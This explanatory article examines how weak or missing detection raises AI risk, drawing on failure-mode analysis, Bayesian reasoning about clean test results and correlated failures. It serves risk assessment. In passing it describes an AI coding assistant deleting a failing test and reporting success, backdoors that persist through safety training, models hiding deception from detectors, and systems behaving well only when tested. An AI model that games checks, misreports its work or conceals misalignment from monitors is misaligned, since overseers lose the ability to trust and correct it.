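# Missing detection tools as an amplifier of AI risk

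## What detection means in an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of how an AI system might contribute to harm, how likely that is and how bad the harm would be. Detection matters because some of the most important properties of these systems show no obvious sign. A model may behave well during testing and badly elsewhere, or have an ability that nobody has thought to test. Where no reliable method exists for finding such a property, analysts often treat the gap as increasing the other risks in the assessment.

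Detection is difficult partly because developers build AI systems by fitting an enormous number of free variables to data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers therefore lack a first-principles blueprint of a model's internal logic. Nobody knows what deception looks like inside a language model as clearly as an engineer knows what a crack in a bearing looks like. The paper described the results of interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model functions internally, as limited so far.

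### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a wet floor, and harm is the damage that results, such as a broken wrist. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards, and Touzet and colleagues adopt it for AI.

ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its overall process from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because it focuses on harm to people. The narrower Guide 51 definition is more useful for questions about detection because it separates how often harm happens from how far it goes before someone stops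 it, and a detector might change either.

A model's score on a test of hacking skill measures a hazard, and Touzet and colleagues insist that the score is an input to a risk model, never the output. To estimate the risk, an analyst still has to ask who would use the skill, against which target and through what steps, including those at which somebody might notice the attack.

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Detection matters in at least two of these stages. During analysis, evaluators rely on it to learn what the system is like. During mitigation, operators use it as a safeguard, because a monitor that catches bad conduct gives them a chance to stop it. A poor detector therefore lets dangerous conduct through and leaves the assessment that should have warned of it with worse information.

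### Detection rate, miss rate and false alarm rate

A detection method can correctly flag a problem, correctly report none, miss a problem, or raise a false alarm. Suppose a company runs a monitor over 1,000 working sessions of an AI coding assistant, and the assistant did something unauthorised in 20 of them.

| | Monitor flags the session | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour present (20) | 15 caught | 5 missed |
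| No misbehaviour (980) | 49 false alarms | 931 correctly passed |

The detection rate is the share of real cases that the method catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the method wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are mistaken. In this example the false alarm rate is only 5%, but 49 of the monitor's 64 flags are mistaken because harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones. About three flags in four therefore waste a reviewer's time. A team that tires of mistaken flags may make the monitor less sensitive, which raises the miss rate.

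The false alarms in the bottom-left cell are annoying, but the company can see them. The missed cases in the top-right cell matter most for a risk assessment, and the company cannot see them. Its staff know that 936 sessions produced a clean result, meaning the check found nothing wrong, but they don't know that five of those results were false. Nobody can therefore calculate a detection rate from a monitor's own logs. Researchers get round this with planted cases, which are flaws or hidden abilities that they deliberately put into a model so that they know the right answer beforehand.

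### Misbehaviour and dangerous capability

Two different things may need detecting. The first is misbehaviour, which is conduct by an AI system that its developer or user did not authorise and would stop if they saw it. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a program that fails a test might delete the test and report success. The term also covers tendencies, so a model that tends to cut such corners has a problem even when it has no opportunity to do so.

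A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm if used, whether or not the system tends to use it. A chat assistant that can write a flawless imitation of a bank's security email has such a capability, even if customers have only asked it for recipes. One of the illustrative scenarios in Touzet and colleagues begins with the public release of a model that can produce convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards.

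The distinction matters because misbehaviour and capabilities are found in different ways. Finding misbehaviour requires watching what a system does or creating situations that could lead it to misbehave. Finding a capability requires elicitation, which means trying to bring the capability out, and a low-effort or unlucky attempt may miss a real ability. If a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, that shows it can do the task, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time.

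In misbehaviour detection, a case is usually a session or an action, and a busy monitor may check millions of them, whereas in capability detection a case is a whole model, so there are far fewer cases. A figure such as "90% detection" therefore means little until the assessor knows what it is a percentage of.

Success at monitoring an AI system's conduct does not carry over to testing its capabilities, or the other way around. A company might watch its assistant closely and still have no idea what a determined criminal could do with it, and a thorough capability test may reveal nothing about how the system behaves when nobody gives it a dangerous task.

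### Before release, during use, after harm

Before release, detection means testing. Evaluators question the model, set it tasks and try to provoke failures. This is the best time to find a problem, because the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or decide not to release it. But the tests take place in artificial conditions, and Touzet and colleagues think observing outputs in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about behaviour in other environments.

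During use, the conditions are real, but a monitor, a user or a security team has to detect a failure in time to prevent at least some of the harm. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone able to act. Two monitors with the same detection rate can differ greatly in value if one takes seconds and the other takes weeks.

Detection after harm covers complaints, investigations and incident reports. It comes too late for the first victim, but it can still prevent a repetition, limit the damage and correct the risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to include incidents as well as evaluations so that the assessment can be corrected.

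At each of these moments, detection lowers risk only if someone can respond. In the coding example, the monitor caught 15 of 20 cases. If staff intervene in time in nine of those 15, the other 11 of the 20 still go ahead, so the detection rate is 75% but the prevention rate is only 45%. Detection can also fail to prevent any harm at all. For example, a developer may discover a dangerous capability a month after publishing a model for anyone to download, and have no way to recall the copies.

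Engineers have long recorded detection and response together. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) required analysts to record how an operator would learn of each failure and what the operator could do about it, including the consequences of a probable wrong reaction. Analysts also had to consider false readings from broken indicators. Touzet and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart in which an automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the person with the power to override it intervenes late.

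### Amplifiers and cumulative risk models

An amplifier is a factor that causes no harm itself but raises the probability or severity of harm from other causes. For example, a broken smoke alarm raises the risk from fire by an amount that depends on how likely fires are and how quickly people would otherwise have got out. A missing detector for AI misbehaviour is also an amplifier, because its absence adds to harm only if there is misbehaviour to find.

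"Amplify" is also used more loosely. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, amplifies existing risks. In this looser sense, the technology itself makes older dangers such as cybercrime worse. The narrower sense concerns a gap in people's knowledge of the technology.

To estimate how much an amplifier adds to the overall risk, an analyst needs a way to combine it with the other factors. A cumulative risk model combines several factors, or repeated exposures, into one overall risk. The phrase is a plain description of several familiar techniques, not a standard term in AI research.

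- An additive model gives each factor a score and sums the scores, so that poor detection contributes some points to a total.
- A chain model multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps that lead from hazard to harm, with failure to detect as one of the steps.
- A model over time accumulates the chance of harm across many uses or a long period, so that a failure which is unlikely on any one day may become likely over a year.

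The chain model is the closest to what Touzet and colleagues recommend. They describe a risk scenario as an ordered sequence of events from one hazard to one concrete harm, with marks at the points where a barrier may hold or fail. Their phishing scenario continues as a series of yes-or-no questions: does someone adapt the model for attacks, can existing defences detect the new method, and does the attack compromise critical infrastructure? Detection is the middle link, and if existing defences can't detect the method, the worst branch becomes possible.

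### Where detection ratings come from

The practice of asking whether anyone would notice each possible failure comes from safety engineering. Histories usually start with a 1949 US military procedure, MIL-P-1629. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) treats it as the foundation of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace how each failure affects the rest. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that authors disagree about both the year FMEA was created and who invented it, and that some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, when Ford and Toyota were already using it.

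By 1980 the military procedure had a place for detection, though not yet a score. Each line of the worksheet recorded how the operator would learn of the failure, whether by a warning device, a sensor, some other sign or nothing at all. The ranking itself left detection out. The Department of Defense had analysts sort failures into four classes of severity, from catastrophic to minor, and estimate their probability. Where good data existed, they calculated a criticality number for each way of failing:

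C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the failure rate of the part, α the fraction of its failures that take this form, t the operating time, and β the probability that such a failure leads to the loss in question. None of these terms depends on whether anyone notices the failure.

The Department did require a longer analysis for an undetectable failure. Ordinarily the analyst treated each failure as the only one in the system. If the operator had no way of discovering it, the analyst also had to ask what a second failure would do on top of the first. For example, a relief valve that has rusted shut has no effect until the pressure rises past its limit for some unrelated reason and the tank bursts. This is a mechanical example of the amplifier argument. The longer analysis arguably captures the problem better than a score does, because the analyst has to name the second event.

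The car industry's version of FMEA introduced numerical ratings. Ford brought the method into car manufacturing in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) dates the industry's consolidated standard to 1993. In this version, analysts rate every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detection, then multiply the three ratings. A 2019 industry handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives detection the least weight.

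The detection scale is easy to misread because a high score normally means that the failure is hard to detect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) makes this explicit by calling the score the difficulty of detection. But Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides on software defects, describes detection as how easy a defect is to spot. Barsalou also gives the scale backwards in one sentence, although his worked example uses 10 for a very poor detection measure or none. Anyone who reuses a detection rating from another assessment should check whether a high number means that the failure is hard or easy to detect.

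Medical physicists avoid the trap by calling the score "lack of detectability". For *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, which covers the machines that deliver radiotherapy, 25 practising physicists scored possible failures on occurrence, severity and lack of detectability to find out which routine checks do most to keep patients safe. The scores were judgements by people with a median of 20 years' experience, about equipment whose faults the profession knows well.

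AI offers less of that experience. The 1980 military standard expressly excluded software, although engineers had already begun to apply the method to it. For a driverless vehicle, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events* identifies the difficulty as finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to study the effects of a failure. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, are more hopeful. They apply the radiotherapy approach to machine-learning tools in hospitals and argue that the risk rating can systematically include how well people can interpret a system's workings. Their proposal benefits from its setting, because the clinic can map the whole workflow around the tool step by step.

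Touzet and colleagues apply the method to the harder case of a general-purpose model. The component is the training that is supposed to align the system with human wishes, and the failure is deceptive alignment, in which the system only appears to share those wishes. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and they conclude that the resulting extreme score justifies significant investment in further study and mitigation. The example is illustrative, and its detection rating follows from the definition of deception rather than from a measured detection rate.

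## How missing detection raises overall risk

In Touzet and colleagues' deceptive-alignment example, a very poor detection rating helped push the score to its extreme. The score doesn't show how failing to detect a flaw leads to more harm. Without a detector, a flaw can stay active for longer and the same exposure can recur. People may also focus repairs on the failures they can see, and a clean result can look more reassuring than it should.

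The word "amplifier" usually refers to social pressures. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply it to race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and unpredictability, which they think make every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. They do not list missing detection separately, but it interacts with the factors they do list. For example, a company racing a competitor has less time for testing, so it releases its product with flaws that another month of work would have exposed.

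### A flaw stays active longer

Take a customer-service assistant that goes into use with a hidden flaw: certain unusual requests make it reveal another customer's records. Somebody may make such a request before the company finds the flaw, or the company may repair it first. The company might also retire the assistant before either happens. If harm occurs at a steady rate h, detection and repair at a steady rate m, and the service life is T, the chance of harm is

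P = h / (h + m) × (1 − e^(−(h + m)T))

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that harm or repair happens within the service life. The fraction in front is the share of those cases in which harm comes first. Without detection, m is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−hT). The mean delay before detection and repair is 1/m, so a mean delay of one month corresponds to m = 12 per year.

The table assumes the flaw is present and uses h = 0.1 a year, or one harmful event every ten years on average.

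| Mean delay before detection and repair | Chance of harm in 2 years | Chance of harm in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | 18% | 63% |
| One year | 8% | 9% |
| One month | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Over two years, even slow detection more than halves the risk. Over ten years the difference is much larger, because the chance of harm keeps rising towards 100% without detection. Detection keeps that chance from exceeding h/(h + m), which is about 9% for a one-year delay, however long the assistant stays in service.

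The delay has to include all the time from the start of the failure to the end of the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe four steps: people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. They add that these steps can overlap and that an automatic limit may act on a warning sign before anybody understands the cause. If a monitor raises an alert within an hour but the repair takes a year, the chance of harm is still about 8%.

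Published figures for detection delay may cover only part of this sequence. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a statistical model for continuous AI risk monitoring, proves an upper limit on the average time between a lasting rise in risk and the moment the estimated risk crosses an alarm threshold. The limit excludes any time the model needs to detect that conditions have changed and its old settings no longer fit. An assessor who treated this limit as the whole delay would understate the chance of harm.

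Grey and Segerie describe a real case from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards text that was fluent but as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. The delay did little harm because the model had no users yet.

The formula simplifies by treating rates as constant. In practice, a flaw may be harmless until the assistant gets access to a new database, and detection may become less likely once the obvious checks have found nothing. The formula also counts only the first harmful event. If nobody connects the first leak of records with the assistant, more leaks can follow, so a missing detector raises severity as well as probability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping the source late may prevent further damage but leave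 the earlier damage in place.

### Exposure repeats

A developer rarely releases only one model. Suppose it makes ten independent releases, each with a 10% chance of containing a flaw like the one above and each in service for two years. Without detection, the chance that a given release causes harm is 10% of 18%, or 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the ten causes harm is 1 − (1 − 0.018)^10, or about 17%. With a one-month delay in detection, it is about 0.8%.

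This is a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough for the bad outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that the total probability in such a model is at least as high as that of the most likely condition. A risk that looks tolerable for one release can therefore become serious across a company's whole output, or an industry's.

The calculation assumes that the ten releases are independent. If they are copies of one model, they all have the flaw or none of them does. With the same numbers and no detection, the chance that at least one copy causes harm is 8.6%, about half the figure for independent models, but the chance that two or more cause harm rises from 1.3% to 5.7%. The expected number of harmful deployments is the same in both cases. Copying concentrates the harm in fewer, worse outcomes, which is usually worse for anyone who has to pay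 for recovery or keep a service running.

Copies have an advantage that depends on detection, because a flaw discovered in one deployment can then be repaired in all ten. If the flaw becomes known across all ten after one month on average, the chance of any harm falls from 8.6% to about 0.8%.

Experiments support the idea that copies of the same model fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another, scored by fixed rules rather than an AI judge. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Two agents that fail independently, each 40% of the time, would both fail in only 25% of such missions.

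Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since a poor first step can spoil the second. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent with one that used a different model, the association became significantly weaker. Choosing that model from another company did not significantly weaken it further, contrary to their prediction. The headline figure comes from one mid-sized model, so it shows that the problem can be severe, but not how severe it is in general.

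Different models are not fully independent either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that the number of providers may overstate a system's diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment from long before modern AI. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task.

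Successive releases from one developer share data, methods and staff, so ten of them are probably less independent than ten unrelated models, though not as alike as ten copies. Such overlap also makes one AI system less useful for checking another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) states that "a perfectly correlated auditor adds nothing".

### Repair leaves the unseen failures behind

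Developers repair the failures they know about. If a coding assistant has 100 distinct faults and testing can reveal 80 of them, a thorough round of repair leaves 20 that testing cannot reveal. The assistant is safer than before, but the developer learns nothing about the remaining faults from further clean results on the same tests.

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that AI developers could probably fix the problems they can see in the same way, so if AI does cause a catastrophe, it will most likely come from a problem for which this loop fails. The essay concludes that work on reducing extreme risk should concentrate on such problems.

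That division seems too sharp. The loop can work for most failures but miss one kind, or expose a failure late but before it becomes a disaster. Improving a detector can also move a problem from the hidden group to the visible one. The argument is still a good reason to distrust a falling count of known failures, which could mean that failures are becoming rarer or that the remaining ones are harder to see.

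*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, illustrates the argument with a toy model. Growing AI systems produce four kinds of failure, and the developer detects and corrects three. The developer never detects the fourth, deception, which starts as 10% of all failures. Observed alignment is the share of detected failures that the developer has corrected, so it stays at 100% by construction. True alignment also counts undetected failures. Measured on each new batch of failures, it falls from 90% for the smallest system modeled to about 48% for a system with a million adjustable values.

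The fall in true alignment follows from Canale's assumption that undetected failures grow fastest with size. Canale notes that if they grew at the same rate as the fastest-growing detected kind, true alignment would level off at two-thirds, and if they grew more slowly, it would approach 100%. The toy model therefore can't be used to determine whether real systems are getting worse, but it does show that an observed score of 100% is compatible with all three outcomes.

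An audit helps less than it may appear to. In Canale's model, an audit finds some of the hidden failures and adds them to the known ones. If true alignment is 48% and the audit finds 80% of the hidden failures, the audited figure is about 53%. If it finds 20% of them, the figure is 82%. If such an audit raises no false alarms, it never understates alignment, but the more hidden failures it misses, the more it overstates alignment.

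Canale also ran an experiment on open models from the Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable values. He planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes. This directly shows that knowing where a flaw lies can determine whether repair works, although a deliberately planted backdoor may differ from flaws that arise by themselves.

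Besides leaving in place the failures that detectors miss, training could create new ones. If a developer penalises whatever a detector flags, a model can avoid the penalty by dropping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form that the detector misses, and both changes earn the same reward. Touzet and colleagues similarly cited training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers as a cause of deceptive alignment. The concern also applies to training that penalises bad intentions in a model's written reasoning.

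The evidence is mixed on whether training against a detector teaches a model to conceal deception. Canale cites earlier work in which training against a backdoor taught a model to hide its trigger. He also cites a preprint on models overseen by a lie detector, where the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a small model to 14% in a very large one. The detector there caught 99% of lies, and the improvement with size was robust only when the detection rate was at least 80%. The risk that training against a detector selects for concealment may therefore be fairly low with a good detector and higher with a weak one. An assessor should at least ask whether the developer used the detector during training, because its detection rate on older models may no longer apply.

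### A clean result gives false assurance

A clean result should lower the estimated chance of a flaw, but by an amount that depends on the test. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the prior, which is the estimated chance of a flaw before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a flaw, so the prior is 10%. The test wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound models (5%) and clears the other 855.

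| Detection rate | Flawed models cleared | Sound models cleared | Chance that a cleared model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

A developer receives the same pass whether a test detects 90%, 30% or 5% of flawed models. At 90%, the pass is valuable evidence that the model is sound. At 30%, it barely changes the estimated chance of a flaw, and at 5% it doesn't change the estimate at all, because the test passes flawed and sound models equally often.

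A weak test creates false assurance when a developer treats it as a strong one. If the true detection rate is 30% but the developer assumes 90%, the developer will estimate a 1.2% chance of a flaw when the actual chance is more than six times as high. A company that would keep a model under restrictions at 7% but release it freely at 1% will then make the wrong choice, and it would have chosen better with no test.

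*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the company APIsec, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Its example uses 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set, and compares an unsafe model with one that produces harmful answers half as often. The paper doesn't specify the prior odds that the tested model is the unsafe one, so the table below assumes an even chance.

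| Harmful answers from the unsafe model | Chance that the model is unsafe after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | just under 50% |

A clean result is strong evidence that a model is free of common failures, and Kaur objects to the view that such benchmarks are close to worthless. But the same 520 clean answers are almost no evidence about rare failures, because an unsafe model would probably have passed too. Testing for a failure ten times as rare takes about ten times as many prompts. Extra prompts don't help if the testing method provokes harmful output from safe and unsafe models equally often, because a clean result is then equally likely from either.

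Kaur's calculation treats the prompts as approximately independent trials, an assumption that fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes what it calls a naive safety case, in which a misaligned AI system has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on each input. About 1,000 tests without misbehaviour would then lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned system that misbehaves only outside tests would also pass all 1,000, so the probability would stay at 50%.

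The error can then weaken other safeguards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an established method of accident analysis to AI, describes operators who keep controls designed for weaker systems because they underestimate a system that has gained new abilities or underperformed in tests. In another scenario, the people in charge believe that testing before release has verified a system's alignment, but the system is concealing its misalignment until conditions suit it.

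*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats missing detection as a failure in its own right. The paper considers plans in which AI agents help work out how to make their successors safe. If such a plan fails openly, developers know they have no solution and can choose to stop. But the research might contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then go ahead, believing they had succeeded.

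### When missing detection adds little

The delay formula also shows that the argument is weak when harm follows almost at once, because detection during use comes too late. If a flaw causes harm after four days on average and the mean delay before repair is one month, detection lowers the chance of harm from nearly 100% to about 88%. Money spent on finding such a flaw before release, or on preventing the harmful action, would do far more good.

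Detection also prevents nothing if no response is possible, as with a published model that nobody can recall. In the formula, m is the rate of detection and repair together, so an alarm that nobody can act on leaves m at zero. A hospital, for example, may discover a fault in a system it cannot switch off without stopping treatment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this sort of dependence, in which an organisation keeps the legal authority and the physical means to shut a system down but has no workable alternative. Fallback systems and rehearsed procedures would then reduce the risk more than a better monitor.

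Missing detection also adds little risk when a flaw is very unlikely to exist. If the chance that a flaw exists is one in a million, and the chance that it would then cause harm over two years is 18%, perfect detection removes a risk of about one in five million. That might still matter if the harm were catastrophic, but for ordinary failures a developer would have better uses for the money.

### Whether the argument is unfalsifiable

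A sceptic may object that this approach can justify any fear. If a test finds a flaw, the system is dangerous, and if no test can find one, the flaw must be well hidden and the system is still dangerous. If every possible observation supports an argument, the argument provides no information about the world.

The objection is right about that argument, but the case for counting missing detection does not depend on it. A test that nobody has run does not change the prior. In the Bayes example, the prior stays at 10% and does not rise to 20% just because the flaw would be hard to see. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that gaps in AI evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

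Missing detection raises risk because developers release flawed models that they could otherwise have caught and repaired. Suppose a developer has 100 flawed models. A test with a 90% detection rate would catch 90 of them and let the developer repair them before release. Without the test, all 100 are released with their flaws. The flaws are equally common in both cases, so the extra harm comes from the missed repairs.

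This makes the estimate depend heavily on the prior, which needs its own support. That support might come from flaws in similar models, known incentives in the training process, or incidents. If an assessor chooses a prior of 10% without any such support, the final figure is just as arbitrary, however careful the arithmetic. An assessor who raises the prior because the flaw is hard to detect, and then scores detection as poor, has counted the same gap twice.

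A fair way to check whether somebody holds an unfalsifiable view is to ask how a clean test result would change their estimate. If a test has a 30% detection rate, a clean result should lower a 10% prior to 7.6%. Someone who refuses to lower it at all is in effect claiming that the test cannot tell flawed models from sound ones, which researchers can check by running the test on models with planted flaws. A sceptic who takes the clean result as proof of safety is claiming a detection rate close to 100%, and researchers can check that claim the same way.

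Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are sceptical of catastrophic AI forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if people do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled whether it was on course. They place catastrophic misalignment in the same category. If they are right, better detection is valuable even to someone who expects it to find nothing, because it could lower the estimated risk.

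If a developer declines to run an existing test, or runs it and does not publish the results, that decision may itself be evidence of risk, since companies have more reason to publish good news than bad. This inference does not apply where nobody has yet invented a suitable test, because the developer has made no such decision.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor more broadly question how much detecting flaws in models matters. They argue that the primary defences against both misuse and misalignment must lie downstream of the model, where harm would occur. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want it for marketing or for phishing, and the model lacks the information to distinguish the two, because that information exists only in the attacker's plans and software. Email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training can stop a phishing attack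 whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Outside defences lower h, the harm rate in the delay formula. If they cut it from 0.1 to 0.01 a year in the first example, the chance of harm over two years is about 2% with no detection at all, compared with 8% if the harm rate stays at 0.1 and the flaw is detected after a year on average. Some of these defences also work without any warning. For example, a customer-service assistant without access to payment records cannot leak them, even if nobody learns of its flaw.

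The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is also less pessimistic about detection. It treats deception by AI systems as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and says that better AI can help detect deception as well as practise it. Defenders can examine a system's internals, although the essay concedes that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in interpretability. It also argues that a system would have to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it power over important decisions.

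That last point is the weakest part of the case. Trying systems in minor roles screens out those that misbehave visibly, but it is much less effective against a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, or a system that behaves well until it has more power. These are the cases that make missing detection worrying. The essay acknowledges deceptive alignment as a more sophisticated version of the concern, but its reply relies on detection improving.

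Defences outside the AI model often depend on detection too. Email filters and the screening of orders for dangerous biological material both miss some of the threats they are meant to catch. Such defences look for the attack instead of the flaw in the model, which may be easier, especially where defenders have decades of practice. They help less when an AI system misbehaves inside a company that has given it legitimate access, because its actions come from an authorised account and may resemble its normal work.

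The writer Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but is more pessimistic about risk. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its dangers emerge unexpectedly and are unknown even to its developers, and that this can justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, works regardless of when or where a risk arises. They also doubt that restrictions can hold back dangerous capabilities for more than a few months, because models that anyone can download follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

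Their answer is a persuasive case for building outside defences, but a less persuasive reason to rely on defences that don't yet exist. They themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that government action on resilience has been underwhelming. Thompson's concern also partly holds, because a hospital prepares best for an attack that somebody has described to it, and finding a capability early gives the people who must defend against it time to prepare.

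The two approaches are compatible. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares them to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. In a risk assessment, the value of h should therefore reflect the defences in place around a system. The same undetected flaw may deserve urgent attention in a poorly protected hospital but little attention in an assistant with access to almost nothing.

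### Whether detectors breed complacency

Better detection could also make people careless. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that safety measures that only suppress dangerous outputs "can create a false sense of security", because a little further training can restore the underlying capabilities. Similarly, staff who trust a monitor may check less of an AI system's work themselves, or give the system more access than they otherwise would.

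Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how many cases the reviewers and the monitor each catch. Suppose human reviewers catch 40% of cases and the company adds a monitor that catches 75%. If the two miss cases independently and the reviewers stay alert, together they catch 85%. If the reviewers stop checking entirely, the monitor alone still catches 75%, which is better than before. But if the monitor catches only 30% and the reviewers stop checking, the share of cases caught falls from 40% to 30%.

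Giving an AI more access can do more damage than watching it less closely. In the first worked example, detection with a one-year delay reduced the chance of harm over two years from 18% to 8%. If confidence in the monitor leads the company to expand the assistant's role and the harm rate triples, the chance of harm rises to 21%, which is higher than the 18% with no monitor.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI audit layer can be useful even if it misses some cases, because it can prompt someone to look again at the right moment. The paper describes silent omissions as the most consequential failures in safety-critical work and notes that trained people also get tired and lose attention. It recommends that evaluators measure how much safer the whole arrangement becomes, including how far people follow the system's advice and whether they trust it too much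 or too little. The monitor's detection rate alone doesn't measure how people behave when they use it.

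## Putting detection into a risk model

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent that works on its own and can read staff email, query the customer database, change internal code and send messages outside the company. The insurer mainly worries that the agent will send customer records to someone who should not have them. A hidden flaw might make it do so in unusual circumstances, and the insurer has only imperfect ways of detecting such a flaw.

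Analysts can assess such a case with several established methods, and their choice greatly affects how much weight detection gets. The same weak detector may add a few points to a total score under one method and multiply the risk by eight under another.

### Checklist scores

The quickest method is a checklist. An assessor scores each system from 0 to 3 on each of several risk factors and adds up the scores. Here the insurer compares its agent with a tool that only summarises meetings.

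| Factor | Insurer's agent | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of permissions | 3 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of data | 3 | 1 |
| Freedom to act without approval | 2 | 0 |
| Weakness of detection | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

Weak detection adds three points to both the summariser's total and the agent's, although it matters far more for the agent. The summariser can't send anything anywhere, so a detector would have little to catch. Adding the scores counts weak detection as a separate risk, even though its effect is to make other risks larger.

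Adding points would work if each point stood for a fixed multiple of risk, such as ten, because adding points would then be equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In the event tree below, removing all detection multiplies the agent's risk by about eight, so weak detection would add roughly one point on that scale. But if the points have no defined meaning, the insurer can't compare the total with a limit on acceptable risk.

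Touzet and colleagues call this kind of method semi-quantitative because it attaches numbers to qualitative judgements. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise.

A checklist is the right choice for quickly sorting a hundred systems to decide which ones deserve a proper analysis. To reduce the errors caused by adding scores together, the insurer can make a separate rule that any system with broad permissions and weak detection gets a fuller assessment, whatever its total score.

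### Failure mode and effects analysis

The car industry's traditional FMEA multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number of up to 1,000. The insurer rates two of the agent's possible failures this way. A detection rating of 10 means that people are very unlikely to notice the failure.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
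| Sends the customer database outside the company | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Files supplier invoices under the wrong account | 5 | 8 | 5 | 200 |

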